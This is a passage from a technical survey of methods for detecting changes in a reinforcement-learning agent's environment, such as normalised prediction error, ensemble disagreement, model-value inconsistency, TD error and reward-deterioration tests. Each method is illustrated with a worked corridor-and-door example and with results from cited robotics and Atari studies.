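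These scores depend on the chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 instead of 0.02, Lock would score 256 and Repaint 3,000.

A detector can also use the negative log-likelihood that squared error comes from, with a separate variance for each pixel. Apart from a constant, each pixel then contributes

½ ln σ² + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is half the normalised error. The first term stops the model from predicting a huge variance everywhere during training, but it causes trouble when the score is used as an alarm. Its total is about 13 nats higher for the lamp's four pixels than for four quiet pixels, so the score jumps whenever the lamp comes into view. The normalised error doesn't have this problem.

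### Curiosity that ignores noise

Subtracting the variance is an alternative to dividing by it. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) reward an agent for squared error minus predicted variance, so the lamp earns it nothing on average. Subtraction works for curiosity, where the average reward matters, but suits an alarm less well. With normally distributed noise, the difference averages 0 but has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ², so the noisiest pixels still cause the largest swings. Division makes the swings the same size for every pixel.

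In one experiment, Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error kept giving large rewards for the random pairs, while their network came to reward both kinds of pair equally. They then tested agents in small grid worlds where one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The agent rewarded for raw error visited far fewer places than it did without noise, but their agent was almost unaffected.

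In the Atari game Bank Heist, banks reappear at random positions each time the player's car leaves the maze and returns, so a curious agent drives in and out endlessly. With the variance subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, because driving in and out earns some points by accident when a bank reappears on the car.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction may not remove exactly the random part of the error, and that variance estimates can be unreliable on data unlike the training data. The second limitation is serious for detecting change, because a change produces such data.

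*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can explain an outcome after seeing it, which avoids estimating the noise. In the paper's example, a player who bets that a hidden die shows six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but can explain it afterwards by inferring that the die showed one to five. The model similarly infers a hidden variable from each outcome, then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and that variable. Any remaining error reflects what the model hasn't learned, rather than chance. A penalty keeps the hidden variable independent of the state and action. Without it, the variable could copy the outcome, and the error would always be 0.

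They added this to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts latent states, and tested it in a maze where standing still filled the view with random pixels. The original agent stood still endlessly, while the new one explored as well as it did without noise. In the game Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the original agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone, and the new one found most of the rooms. The new agent also scored much higher on Bank Heist, the opposite of what Mavor-Parker and colleagues found when they removed the noise. The score in that game therefore doesn't reliably measure how well an agent explores.

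A reconstruction error that is computed in hindsight and leaves out chance can't be used to detect a change in the odds. If someone loads a die so that it shows six half the time, each roll can still be explained afterwards, so the error doesn't rise.

A third approach rewards improvement instead of error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to predict how large the world model's error was before its latest update, and use the fall in error as the reward:

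reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

Static produces no reward because the error never falls. In the corridor, the lamp's squared error is 1 before and after every update, so the reward is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. When the door locks, the error at a push, including the lamp's, jumps to 3.56, and the reward is −1.27. If the model then learns that the door stays shut, the error returns to 1 and the reward is +1.27. A negative reward followed by a positive one would therefore indicate a change that the model can learn.

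Under some simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They report better exploration and higher scores than other methods in a noisy 3D maze and in Atari games. But Repaint is learnable too, and its rewards would be −3.43 and then +3.43, larger than Lock's. The method also works only while the model keeps training, so the positive reward arrives after the model has adapted.

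### When the variance absorbs the change

Training the model after deployment can also make the normalised error misleading. A model can reduce its loss on a locked door either by predicting that the door stays shut or by predicting a larger variance. If it only predicts a larger variance, and the standard deviation at the door grows to 0.8, the normalised error from Lock falls from 6,400 to 4 and no longer distinguishes the locked door from the lamp.

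The loss can keep the model in that state. Its gradient with respect to the predicted mean is (μ − x)/σ², so a larger variance weakens the correction to the mean. For a door pixel, the gradient is 0.8/0.02² = 2,000 just after the lock and 0.8/0.8² = 1.25 once the variance has grown. An ordinary pixel that is wrong by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a gradient of 50. Training therefore mostly corrects pixels the model already predicts well. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

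*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli et al., 2022) demonstrates the failure on a simple sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained with the negative log-likelihood still fitted the curve badly after 10 million updates, whereas one trained on squared error fitted it as well as possible after 100,000. The same problem appeared in a dataset for predicting how objects move. The network ignored the most important examples, those that captured the physical interactions, by predicting high uncertainty for them. An agent's contact with a door is also a physical interaction, so a learned variance is most likely to hide a change in events like this, where detecting it matters most.

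Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, treated as a constant during training. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and with β = 1 the mean learns as it would from squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which makes the gradient 1 for both the door pixel and the ordinary pixel above. The mean learns faster, but the variance can still grow while the mean is learning. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), most remedies of this kind add settings to tune and often make the mean less accurate.

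For an alarm, a simpler precaution is to save a copy of the variance predictor before deployment and keep dividing by its output. Lock's score then stays high until the model learns to predict the shut door. An engineer can also compare the old and new variances to find where the model has begun to treat errors as noise.

### A door that sticks more often

Some changes produce no unusual error. Suppose the corridor's door opened on 90% of pushes throughout training and now opens on 50%. Each time the door stays shut, the surprise is −ln 0.1 = 2.3 nats, the same as before the change. A threshold low enough to flag it would have raised a false alarm on about one push in ten in the unchanged corridor.

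The change shows only in how often the door sticks, so the agent has to add up evidence over many pushes. Each push contributes the logarithm of how much more likely its outcome is under the new rate than under the old one:

- The door stays shut: ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 nats
- The door opens: ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 nats

If the door now opens half the time, each push adds an average of 0.51 nats of evidence for a change. Odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a change require ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so an agent that starts from even odds needs about 14 pushes. Five pushes in a row that leave the door shut would be enough, and an unlucky sequence would take much longer. If the rate is still 90%, the total evidence for a change falls by an average of 0.37 nats per push. A CUSUM rule can use these values directly.

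The figure of 14 pushes assumes the agent knows the new rate. If it instead treats every possible rate as equally likely, it needs 16 pushes when half of them fail. Prior odds matter more. An agent that puts the chance of a change at 1 in 1,000 needs another 6.9 nats of evidence, or about 27 pushes in all. A small change takes far longer to detect, and a fall from 90% to 85% would need about 560 pushes.

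Strong evidence of a change doesn't show that the agent should act differently. If a stuck door ends the trip with no reward, pushing was worth 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531 and is now worth 0.295. The detour is worth 0.206, so pushing is still the best action and the agent incurs no regret by doing it. The detour becomes better only when the door opens on fewer than 35% of pushes.

Adding up errors also helps to separate a passing disturbance, such as a bump, from a lasting change. *ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a robot's world model two corrections, both driven by prediction error. The fast one halves about every three steps, so the effect of a bump soon disappears. The slow one doesn't decay and builds up while errors persist, but errors that the model predicts will be noisy change it less. The model uses these corrections to adapt, not to raise an alarm. In simulation, its multi-step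 prediction errors were 16% to 34% lower than the strongest competing model's.

### Using the direction of the error

Normalised error sums squared errors, which discards their direction. In *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that this is a drawback when a robot's movements no longer match its commands, for example because a joint has slipped. They call this an actuation shift. Their world models are frozen, so encoder drift and growing variances can't affect the results.

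A single number is enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose the model's prediction has a constant bias b, a shift moves the outcome by d, and random noise has variance σ². The average squared error is then

(b + d)² + σ² = b² + 2bd + d² + σ²

If the model's bias b is −1 and a fault shifts it by d = +0.5, the squared bias falls from 1 to 0.25, so the fault lowers the error. If b is 0, the shift adds only d², so a shift one-tenth as large adds one-hundredth as much. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole latent vectors, with an added term because the model's error also depends on how far the robot moves. A weakened motor moves the robot less, which can reduce the prediction error. They conclude that only the d² term grows with every shift. Calibrating the model on normal data removes the terms that contain b, but not the movement term.

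The method they propose, ACTUS, asks the frozen model what it would have predicted if the robot had executed a slightly different command. For movement in a plane, it considers four kinds of difference, including a rotation and a change of overall strength. Each one would move the predicted latent state in a particular direction. ACTUS measures the error along those directions only, weighted by the model's normal error:

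s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the error, Σ is its covariance under normal conditions, and the columns of J are the directions. ACTUS adds the scores s over several steps and raises an alarm when the total is too large to be due to chance. Statisticians call this a Rao score test. A shift changes s in proportion to its size, not its square, so small shifts are much easier to detect.

Suppose the latent state has 200 coordinates and a shift moves it by one standard deviation of the noise along one direction. Over 20 steps, the summed normalised error is about 4,000 without the shift, with a standard deviation of about 89. The shift adds only 20, so the AUROC is about 0.56, close to chance. ACTUS computes its test statistic from four directions. This statistic is about 4 without the shift and about 24 with it, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98. That calculation assumes independent errors. Real errors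 aren't independent, so ACTUS lowers the statistic by a factor fitted to normal data.

Li and colleagues tested 254 shifts on three simulated tasks: PushT (pushing a block), TwoRoom (moving between two rooms) and Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm). The measured AUROC was within 0.05 of the value their theory predicted. For the weakest shifts, the normalised error had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60, and ACTUS beat it by up to 0.38. After an alarm, ACTUS estimates the shift and changes the commands to cancel it. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

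| | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 87.3% | 52.0% |
| Shift, no correction | 65.0% | 37.8% |
| Shift, best of five methods that adapt the model | 67.3% | 39.1% |
| Shift, ACTUS | 86.2% | 43.2% |
| Shift, planner told the true shift at the same moment | 86.4% | 44.0% |

The alarm usually came after the first block of five steps because these results pool the scores of 50 episodes run at once with the same fault. A single robot has to gather the same evidence over time. On Cube, one robot running episodes in sequence obtained 86% of the possible gain within 16 episodes. As with the sticking door, the delay depends on the amount of evidence rather than the number of steps, and a robot that barely moves gathers little evidence about its motors.

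Li and colleagues also ran ACTUS on a real SO-101 robot arm with its base joint set 10 degrees off, an error the joint sensors didn't register. From the wrist camera, ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it cut the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation between repeated reaches. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and tested only a single reach without feedback, so this is good evidence for a narrow case. They plan to release the proofs in a supplement when the paper is accepted.

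On the real arm, the model's own error varies between recording sessions, and this variation can look like a small shift. The engineer can't detect a shift smaller than this variation within a single session, no matter how many robots share it, unless they also record normal movements in that session for comparison.

The same idea could separate Lock from Repaint. The corridor's world model can already predict what the door looks like when the agent doesn't push it, which lets us test whether a push had no effect. The test direction is the difference between an open and a shut door. Lock's error lies entirely along that direction. Repaint's error has no component along it, so it would remain unexplained. Li and colleagues use such leftover error to flag disturbances outside the kinds of shift their method tests.

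The method works because someone decides beforehand which kinds of change to look for, but a change of the chosen kind may still not matter to the task. In TwoRoom, ACTUS detected real shifts, as its theory predicted, but they barely affected performance. The uncorrected planner succeeded on 75.2% of attempts with a shift and 76.0% without one.

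## Disagreement among an ensemble of models

The detection signals described so far compare a prediction with what then happens. Ensemble disagreement can be computed before the outcome, so it is useful for choosing where to explore. But because it doesn't use the outcome, it can't detect that a door is locked when the agent pushes it.

### Measuring the spread

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train K models to predict the next state from the current state and action, and measure disagreement as the variance of their predictions:

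D(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction. The actual next state doesn't appear in the formula. Pathak and colleagues use five models, which predict encoded features instead of pixels. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Where data are plentiful, the models make nearly the same predictions. Where data are scarce, their predictions still reflect their different starting weights, so the spread is large. An agent that receives D as a reward therefore seeks out situations that its models haven't yet learned.

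Disagreement also avoids the noisy-TV problem. With enough data, all five predictions of a random event converge on its average outcome. For the corridor's lamp, coded +1 or −1 as before, every model learns to predict 0, so the disagreement falls to 0 although the squared error stays at 1. Pathak and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits, where the reward for random pairs fell almost to zero, as it did for predictable pairs. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the disagreement agent did about as well as an agent rewarded for prediction error when there was no TV, and better when a TV was present.

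*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement to guide exploration in a Dreamer-type world model. The agent, Plan2Explore, has five small networks that predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and action. It trains its exploration policy on imagined trajectories, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward, so it can head for unfamiliar states several steps away. A variant that could look only one step beyond its past experience did worse. After exploring without task rewards, Plan2Explore received a reward function for each task and learned the task inside its world model. On simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received task rewards throughout.

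### Why Lock leaves the spread unchanged

Suppose five models use the earlier coding of +1 for an open door and −1 for a shut one. When the agent is about to push the door, the models predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The average is 1.00 and the disagreement is 0.0002.

The door then locks while the agent is elsewhere. When the agent returns, the door looks the same, and the agent again chooses to push. The models receive the same inputs and their weights haven't changed, so they make the same five predictions, and the disagreement is still 0.0002. The door stays shut, and every model is wrong by about 2.

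An exact identity relates disagreement to error. If y is the actual outcome,

(1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + D

The models' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus their disagreement.

| | Error of the average prediction | Disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, door opens | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Push, after Lock | 4 | 0.0002 | 4.0002 |
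| Lamp, fully learned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the models disagree strongly, their average error will be high whatever happens next, because they can't all be right. They may also agree and all be wrong in the same way, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error.

Sekar and colleagues justify disagreement as an approximation to expected information gain, which is how much the agent should expect to learn about the right model parameters from the next outcome. They write this gain as the total uncertainty about the outcome minus the part due to noise. But the expectation covers only outcomes that the ensemble predicts. Before the first push after Lock, the expected information gain is almost zero because all five models predict an open door. The push then provides a great deal of information because none of them predicted the outcome.

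Swap, Sign rule and, on the agent's usual path, Shortcut also leave disagreement unchanged.

### Unfamiliar states after a change

A change can still raise disagreement later by taking the agent into states that the models haven't learned. A robot with a weakened motor, for example, may fall into positions that never occurred in training.

In the corridor, disagreement can rise after a failed push only if the models have a memory. After the failed push, the agent sees a shut door. If the models receive only the current image, this is the same state that preceded every push in training, so disagreement stays at 0.0002 however many times the agent tries. In Plan2Explore, the models' input includes the history. A push followed by a shut door never occurred in training, so disagreement may rise at the next step. Under Sign rule, disagreement can't rise because the failed push ends the episode.

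Repaint makes the corridor look unfamiliar from the first image. Unless the encoder ignores the wallpaper, disagreement may rise at every step, although the agent's task hasn't changed. Repaint can therefore score higher than Lock on disagreement, as it does on pixel error.

Exploring by disagreement doesn't ensure that an agent finds a new shortcut either. Suppose the shortcut opens off the detour, which the models learned well in training. They disagree little about the detour, so a curious agent has no incentive to go back and look. It would still need the occasional checks described earlier.

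### What retraining does to the spread

Once the models train on data from after the change, disagreement may rise, but not for long. Suppose the agent's memory holds 950 old pushes that opened the door and 50 new ones that didn't. Training on squared error moves every model's prediction towards the average outcome:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

The models' predictions reach about 0.90 at different speeds. If at some point they are 1.00, 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90, the disagreement is about 0.0014, seven times its original level. Once all the predictions are about 0.90, they differ only because the models were trained on different random samples of the data. With samples of 1,000 pushes, the disagreement is then about 0.0002, the same as before the door locked. But the door now never opens, so each push still has a squared error of about 3.6.

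As failed pushes accumulate, the prediction drops further. When the memory holds equal numbers of old and new pushes, every model predicts 0, as it does for the lamp. Averaging keeps disagreement low for random events, but it also keeps disagreement low after a lasting change, because a memory that mixes old and new data makes the door look random.

The agent can avoid this by discarding the old data, so that the predictions move to −1. The models can also avoid it by using the history to tell pushes after the change from those before it. In both cases disagreement falls again once the models have learned, so a monitor has to detect it while it is high.

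### Comparing an ensemble's samples with the outcome

An ensemble can detect Lock at the first push if the detector compares its predictions with the outcome. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe its score. Each model predicts a normal distribution over the next state instead of a single point. The detector draws several samples from each model's distribution and keeps the smallest squared distance to the actual next state s′:

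score = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖², over all samples ŝ from all models

The score is low if any sample from any model comes close to the outcome. Suppose five models supply 20 samples each. After Lock, all 100 samples have the door near +1, while the actual value is −1, so the score is nearly 4. For the lamp, each model predicts a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The closest sample usually lies within a few hundredths of the true value, so the lamp adds almost nothing to the score.

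Taking the minimum works less well when many things are random at once, because a single sample has to match all of them. If 40 lamps flickered independently, the closest of the 100 samples would typically have a squared error of about 47. This error would vary by four or five from step to step, which would hide Lock's error of 4. Summing the scores over time could help, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a version of PEDM that does so with CUSUM.

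Like other detectors based on prediction error, PEDM doesn't distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. The ensemble may also contribute little to its success. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared detectors in six simulated environments and reported an average AUROC of 0.864 for disagreement, 0.917 for PEDM and 0.911 for a single model's prediction error.

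Disagreement probably scored fairly well in this test because three of the four faults altered the sensor readings, by adding noise, zeroing some values or shifting them all. Disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs, and the altered readings were unfamiliar. The fourth fault, a stuck actuator, is more like Lock, because the first wrong outcomes follow familiar states and commands. But the scores cover hundreds of steps after each fault begins, long enough for an agent with a stuck actuator to reach unusual states. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector that ranked best for a stuck engine on a simulated lunar lander only estimated how common each state had been in normal operation, without making any predictions.

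An engineer who has an ensemble can use its disagreement to help interpret the prediction error that follows. A large error after high disagreement probably means that the models hadn't learned that situation. If disagreement was low, a large error means that a familiar situation has turned out differently. When that error is too large to be noise, the cause is probably a changed environment or a faulty sensor.

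### Models that share errors

Lock produces a shared error because every model learned from the same unlocked door. An ensemble's design can also cause shared errors. Plan2Explore's five networks get both their input and their prediction target from one encoder, so anything the encoder drops is missing from all five. If the encoder merges open and shut doors, as described earlier, disagreement and error both stay near zero. Mittag and colleagues' six environments can't reveal this problem because their detectors received either direct physical measurements or a fixed random projection of a simple game's image.

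The usual remedy is to make the models more different from each other. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways to do this, including varying the data samples, loss functions and network designs. Pathak and colleagues compared separately trained models with dropout, which produces varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. Dropout explored less well in Atari games with randomly repeated actions.

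Greater diversity among the models mainly helps in states they haven't learned, where they extrapolate differently. If all the training data show a corridor's door opening, any model that fits the data predicts an open door.

### Disagreement about value

Disagreement about the next state doesn't measure whether the uncertainty matters to the task. Filos and colleagues instead measure disagreement about value, and they need only one world model and one value function. They compute several estimates of the same state's value by running the model forward k steps, adding up the predicted rewards, and using the value function v̂ for everything after that:

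v̂ₖ(s) = r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ v̂(ŝₖ)

With k = 0, the estimate is the value function's output. As k grows, the estimate depends more on the model. A perfect model and a perfect value function would give the same estimate for every k. Filos and colleagues use the term "model-value inconsistency" for the standard deviation across the estimates.

Before Lock, every estimate at the corridor's door is 0.590, so the inconsistency is 0. It is still 0 at the first push after Lock, because this signal too comes before the outcome. Suppose the model then learns that the door stays shut, but the value function hasn't caught up and the policy still pushes. Each imagined step leaves the agent at the door and discounts the old value once more:

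| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0.349 |

The inconsistency is now 0.083. If the model had instead learned the colour of new wallpaper, every estimate would still be 0.590, as long as the new colour didn't affect the value function. If it did, the estimates could diverge, which would be a useful warning that the agent might misjudge the repainted corridor. This signal therefore takes relevance into account, unlike disagreement about the next state.

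Filos and colleagues tested the signal on agents trained on a limited number of levels in each of five video games. Inconsistency was higher on new levels than on the training levels. It fell as the number of training levels grew, while performance on new levels improved. But new levels can differ in layout and appearance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal ignores purely cosmetic changes. Filos and colleagues base their claim that it does on the argument that rewards and values leave out irrelevant detail.

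They also used inconsistency for exploration on a simulated walker, setting every reward below 0.5 to zero to make rewards hard to find. Dreamer scored 80 out of a possible 1,000. Planning with the average of the value estimates raised this to 210, and adding a bonus for inconsistency raised it to 330. An ensemble of separate value functions with the same kind of bonus reached 280. Each score is an average of only three runs, with standard errors of 50 to 70, so the difference between 330 and 280 doesn't clearly show that inconsistency is better. A single model that matches an ensemble is still useful, because an ensemble's size grows with every model added.

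Model-value inconsistency is harder to use in Dreamer for detecting change. Filos and colleagues note that training the value function only on imagined trajectories makes it consistent with the model. Dreamer's value function would therefore adjust to whatever its model had learned about the door, and the inconsistency would fade. If neither the model nor the value function has trained since the door locked, both still assign a value of 0.590 to pushing it, and the inconsistency stays at zero however many times the push fails.

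## Reward prediction error and temporal-difference error

A detector can avoid most irrelevant detail by comparing predicted and actual rewards instead of predicted and actual observations. Reward prediction error is the difference between the two rewards at a single step. Temporal-difference (TD) error also includes the value of the next state, so it can respond before any reward arrives.

### How the errors add up

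For a step that earns reward r and takes the agent from state s to state s′, the TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Neuroscientists link both reward prediction error and TD error to dopamine, and often use one name for both. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) calls TD error the most common formulation of reward prediction error. In an agent with a world model, the two are separate quantities, and one can be large while the other is zero.

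Over a whole trip from a starting state s₀, each intermediate value appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The discounted TD errors therefore add up to

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = return − V(s₀)

The discounted sum of TD errors over an episode equals the agent's return minus the return its value function predicted at the start. A task-irrelevant change, such as new wallpaper, affects neither quantity unless the critic or the policy responds to it, so TD error is by construction more sensitive to task-relevant changes. But the sum measures how much return the old policy loses after a change, which can differ greatly from regret.

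The table shows both errors for the corridor, assuming that a trip ends at the reward, that the agent under Lock and Swap keeps pushing the old door, and that the value function is 0 in the unfamiliar stretch of the longer corridor.

| Change | Reward prediction error | TD error | Total TD error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock | 0 | −0.059 at each push | −0.590 | 0.206 |
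| Swap | 0 | −0.059 at each push | −0.590 | 0.590 |
| Sign rule, sign on | 0 | −0.590 | −0.590 | 0.206 |
| Longer corridor | −1, then +1 | −1, then +1 | −0.241 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.220 |

Under Lock, the agent was expected to reach a state worth 0.656 but is still at the door, which the old value function rates at 0.590. The TD error is 0.9 × (0.590 − 0.656) = −0.059, which is small because the old value function still rates the door as if the next push will work. In the longer corridor, the agent has no regret, but its error is about 17 times as large, at −1, when it reaches the reward's old location and finds nothing.

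The reward prediction error under Lock is 0 because the model never predicted a reward for the push itself. It predicted a reward five steps later, but an agent that stays at the door never reaches the place where that prediction would fail.

### Delayed rewards and noisy values

A detector can catch the missing reward by predicting several steps ahead. With the 15-step predictions that Domberg and Schildbach use, one of the 15 predicted rewards is wrong by 1, so the average error is 0.067. The detector can compute this only after those steps have passed. If the reward lay 30 steps beyond the door, the 15-step window would miss it, and the TD error at the door would shrink to −0.004.

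A longer planning horizon also weakens the signal. An agent that stays in place and receives no reward has a TD error of −(1 − γ)V. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the locked door's TD error to −0.0095, even though the regret rises from 0.206 to 0.860.

Noise in the value function can easily hide errors this small. The value function learns by bootstrapping, which moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), a target that includes another of its own estimates. If the estimates for different states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, ordinary TD errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(1 + 0.9²) = 0.067. The locked door's error of −0.059 is then smaller in magnitude than one standard deviation of the noise. A CUSUM rule with the earlier settings (k = 0.5, h = 8) would need about 22 pushes to raise an alarm.

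TD error can also rise because the agent is improving. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) observed that TD error increased during training as their agent reached episodes with higher returns. They add that tasks with sparser rewards tend to have lower TD errors, so a threshold that suits one task may not suit another.

### When the value function misreads new paint

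Repainting the environment produces no reward prediction error or temporal-difference error only if the reward head and the value function ignore the new paint. If the paint halves every value the critic outputs, for example, the temporal-difference error can change even though the rewards stay the same.

If the walls change colour just as the agent walks through the door, it estimates the next state's value as 0.328 instead of 0.656. The TD error is 0.9 × 0.328 − 0.590 = −0.295, five times the size of Lock's. If the walls change between trips, all the values are halved together, so the only error comes at the reward, which is 0.5 higher than predicted. An agent that responds to the new colour by standing still at the door has a TD error of about −0.03 per step, half of Lock's, and a regret of 0.590.

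Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, show that a colour change can make an agent trained on reward fail. Their agent moved around a grid, earning 1 for each green item and losing 1 for each red one. Every 500,000 steps, they changed or restored the colours of the items and the background. A PPO agent failed completely under the new colours and recovered as soon as the old ones returned, so it had kept its skill but couldn't apply it. PPO's critic learns from the same images, so its value estimates were probably wrong too, though the experiment tracked only reward.

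Steinparz and colleagues then gave the agent a model that predicts the next encoded observation and a separate model that predicts reward. The reward model's loss spiked when they reversed the rewards for the two items, and the observation model's loss spiked when they changed what the agent saw. The observation model's loss was noisier. The agent received these errors as a bonus for exploring:

total reward = α × observation error + β × reward error + (1 − α − β) × task reward

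With α = 0.85 and β = 0, PPO adapted quickly to the colour change. The researchers could set β to 0 because they knew the rewards would stay the same, but an agent that doesn't know what will change has to monitor both errors.

They also tested an agent that learns from stored experience and replays steps with high TD error more often. This helped under fixed conditions but rarely after a change. The corridor suggests why. Once the agent has learned that the door is locked, a push followed by the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.185. A stored push from before the lock led to a state worth 0.656, so its TD error is now 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.185 = +0.405. The agent would therefore keep replaying pushes that no longer open the door.

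### Observation and reward errors on robots

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, compared observation and reward errors in trained DreamerV3 agents. At every step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations and rewards, and they averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and what happened. They wanted a monitor that could trigger an emergency stop without any knowledge of the task.

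A simulated walker fell repeatedly when gravity was raised by 50%. The observation error rose with each fall, and the reward error clearly rose too. When the gear ratio of a simulated robot arm's elbow was tripled while the arm was holding a ball in place, the observation error went from about 0.4 to 1.0 and the reward error rose sharply. But the observation error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball with nothing wrong, so an observation-error threshold high enough to ignore the pick-up would have missed the fault.

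A test on a 600-gram quadcopter gave the opposite result. When the researchers hit it with a broomstick, the observation error peaked clearly, but the reward error fell slightly. The drone earned small rewards for approaching a waypoint and a large one for passing it, so a blow's effect on the reward error depended on the drone's position. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that an error shows that something is abnormal but not whether it matters. They suggest using knowledge of the task to weight the errors. On a car, for example, a sideways error is more dangerous than one along the direction of travel, because the driver can't correct it as directly.

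In Domberg and Schildbach's 2026 experiments, the agent automatically retrained its world model and policy when either of the two errors, which they call residuals, crossed the limit of three standard deviations described earlier. It retrained using only data from after the change. The reward residual is an absolute difference, so an unexpectedly high reward also counts as a change.

| System | Change | Observation residual | Reward |
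|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker, 10 runs | One random joint's gear ratio halved | Varied with the joint | Fell quickly |
| Model car | Moved from simulation to the real track | Surged at once | Fell soon after |
| Model car | Socks on the rear wheels | Barely moved | Fell by about 20% |

The reward residual rose as soon as the walker lost its balance. Most measures were close to their old levels within 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time. The observation residual kept varying because some joints matter much more than others for walking.

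Another test used ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a detailed simulation. Slowing the three actuators in its right hind leg to a third of their speed made it trip and sometimes fall. The method detected the change from the drop in reward, and the robot walked steadily again after an average of about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In one failed run the measures never settled, and the system ended the attempt. The critic's loss was high throughout retraining and began to fall only once the policy and world model had settled. A monitor based on TD error would therefore probably have kept signalling a change after the robot was walking well.

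The model car earned reward for speed and lost it for hitting the edge of the track. The agent trained for 10 million steps in simulation before the researchers moved it to the real car. The observation residual rose sharply at once, before the reward fell, and the car then drove jerkily and crashed. The agent took about 10,000 steps (eight minutes) to drive stably and about 40,000 to match its reward in simulation.

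In the test with socks, the reward residual is more likely to have triggered the retraining that followed. After about 10,000 steps, the car had learned to drive a little more slowly to avoid slipping.

The two tests on the car are the best evidence for tracking both errors, because each error gave the clearer warning in one of them. However, they cover only two changes on one car. Every change in the 2026 experiments was harmful, and the paper reports no false-alarm rates, so the results don't show how the rule handles harmless changes. Either residual alone can trigger the rule, so Repaint would start retraining through the observation residual.

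### Testing for a fall in reward

A monitor can also track reward, without a world model. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Salkham and Cahill, who used a moving average of rewards to detect changing conditions in traffic control. The method in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares recent total reward with what the agent earned while it was first learning, and restarts learning if the reward has fallen far enough. Under Sign rule, the agent still succeeds in half its episodes, which may be better than it did when it was first learning, so the method might not restart learning.

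Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed more sensitive tests for agents that have finished training. Rewards within an episode are correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. The researchers therefore treat all the rewards in an episode as one vector X and estimate its covariance matrix Σ from recorded episodes. Their basic statistic is

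s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a vector of ones. The formula gives noisy steps less weight, and a low s triggers an alarm. If the rewards are normally distributed and all fall by the same amount, Greenberg and Mannor prove that no other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the fall.

Suppose an episode has two steps with independent rewards, whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is 0.2 of its standard deviation of 10.05. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, falls by about one standard deviation. A test on the plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the fault as reliably.

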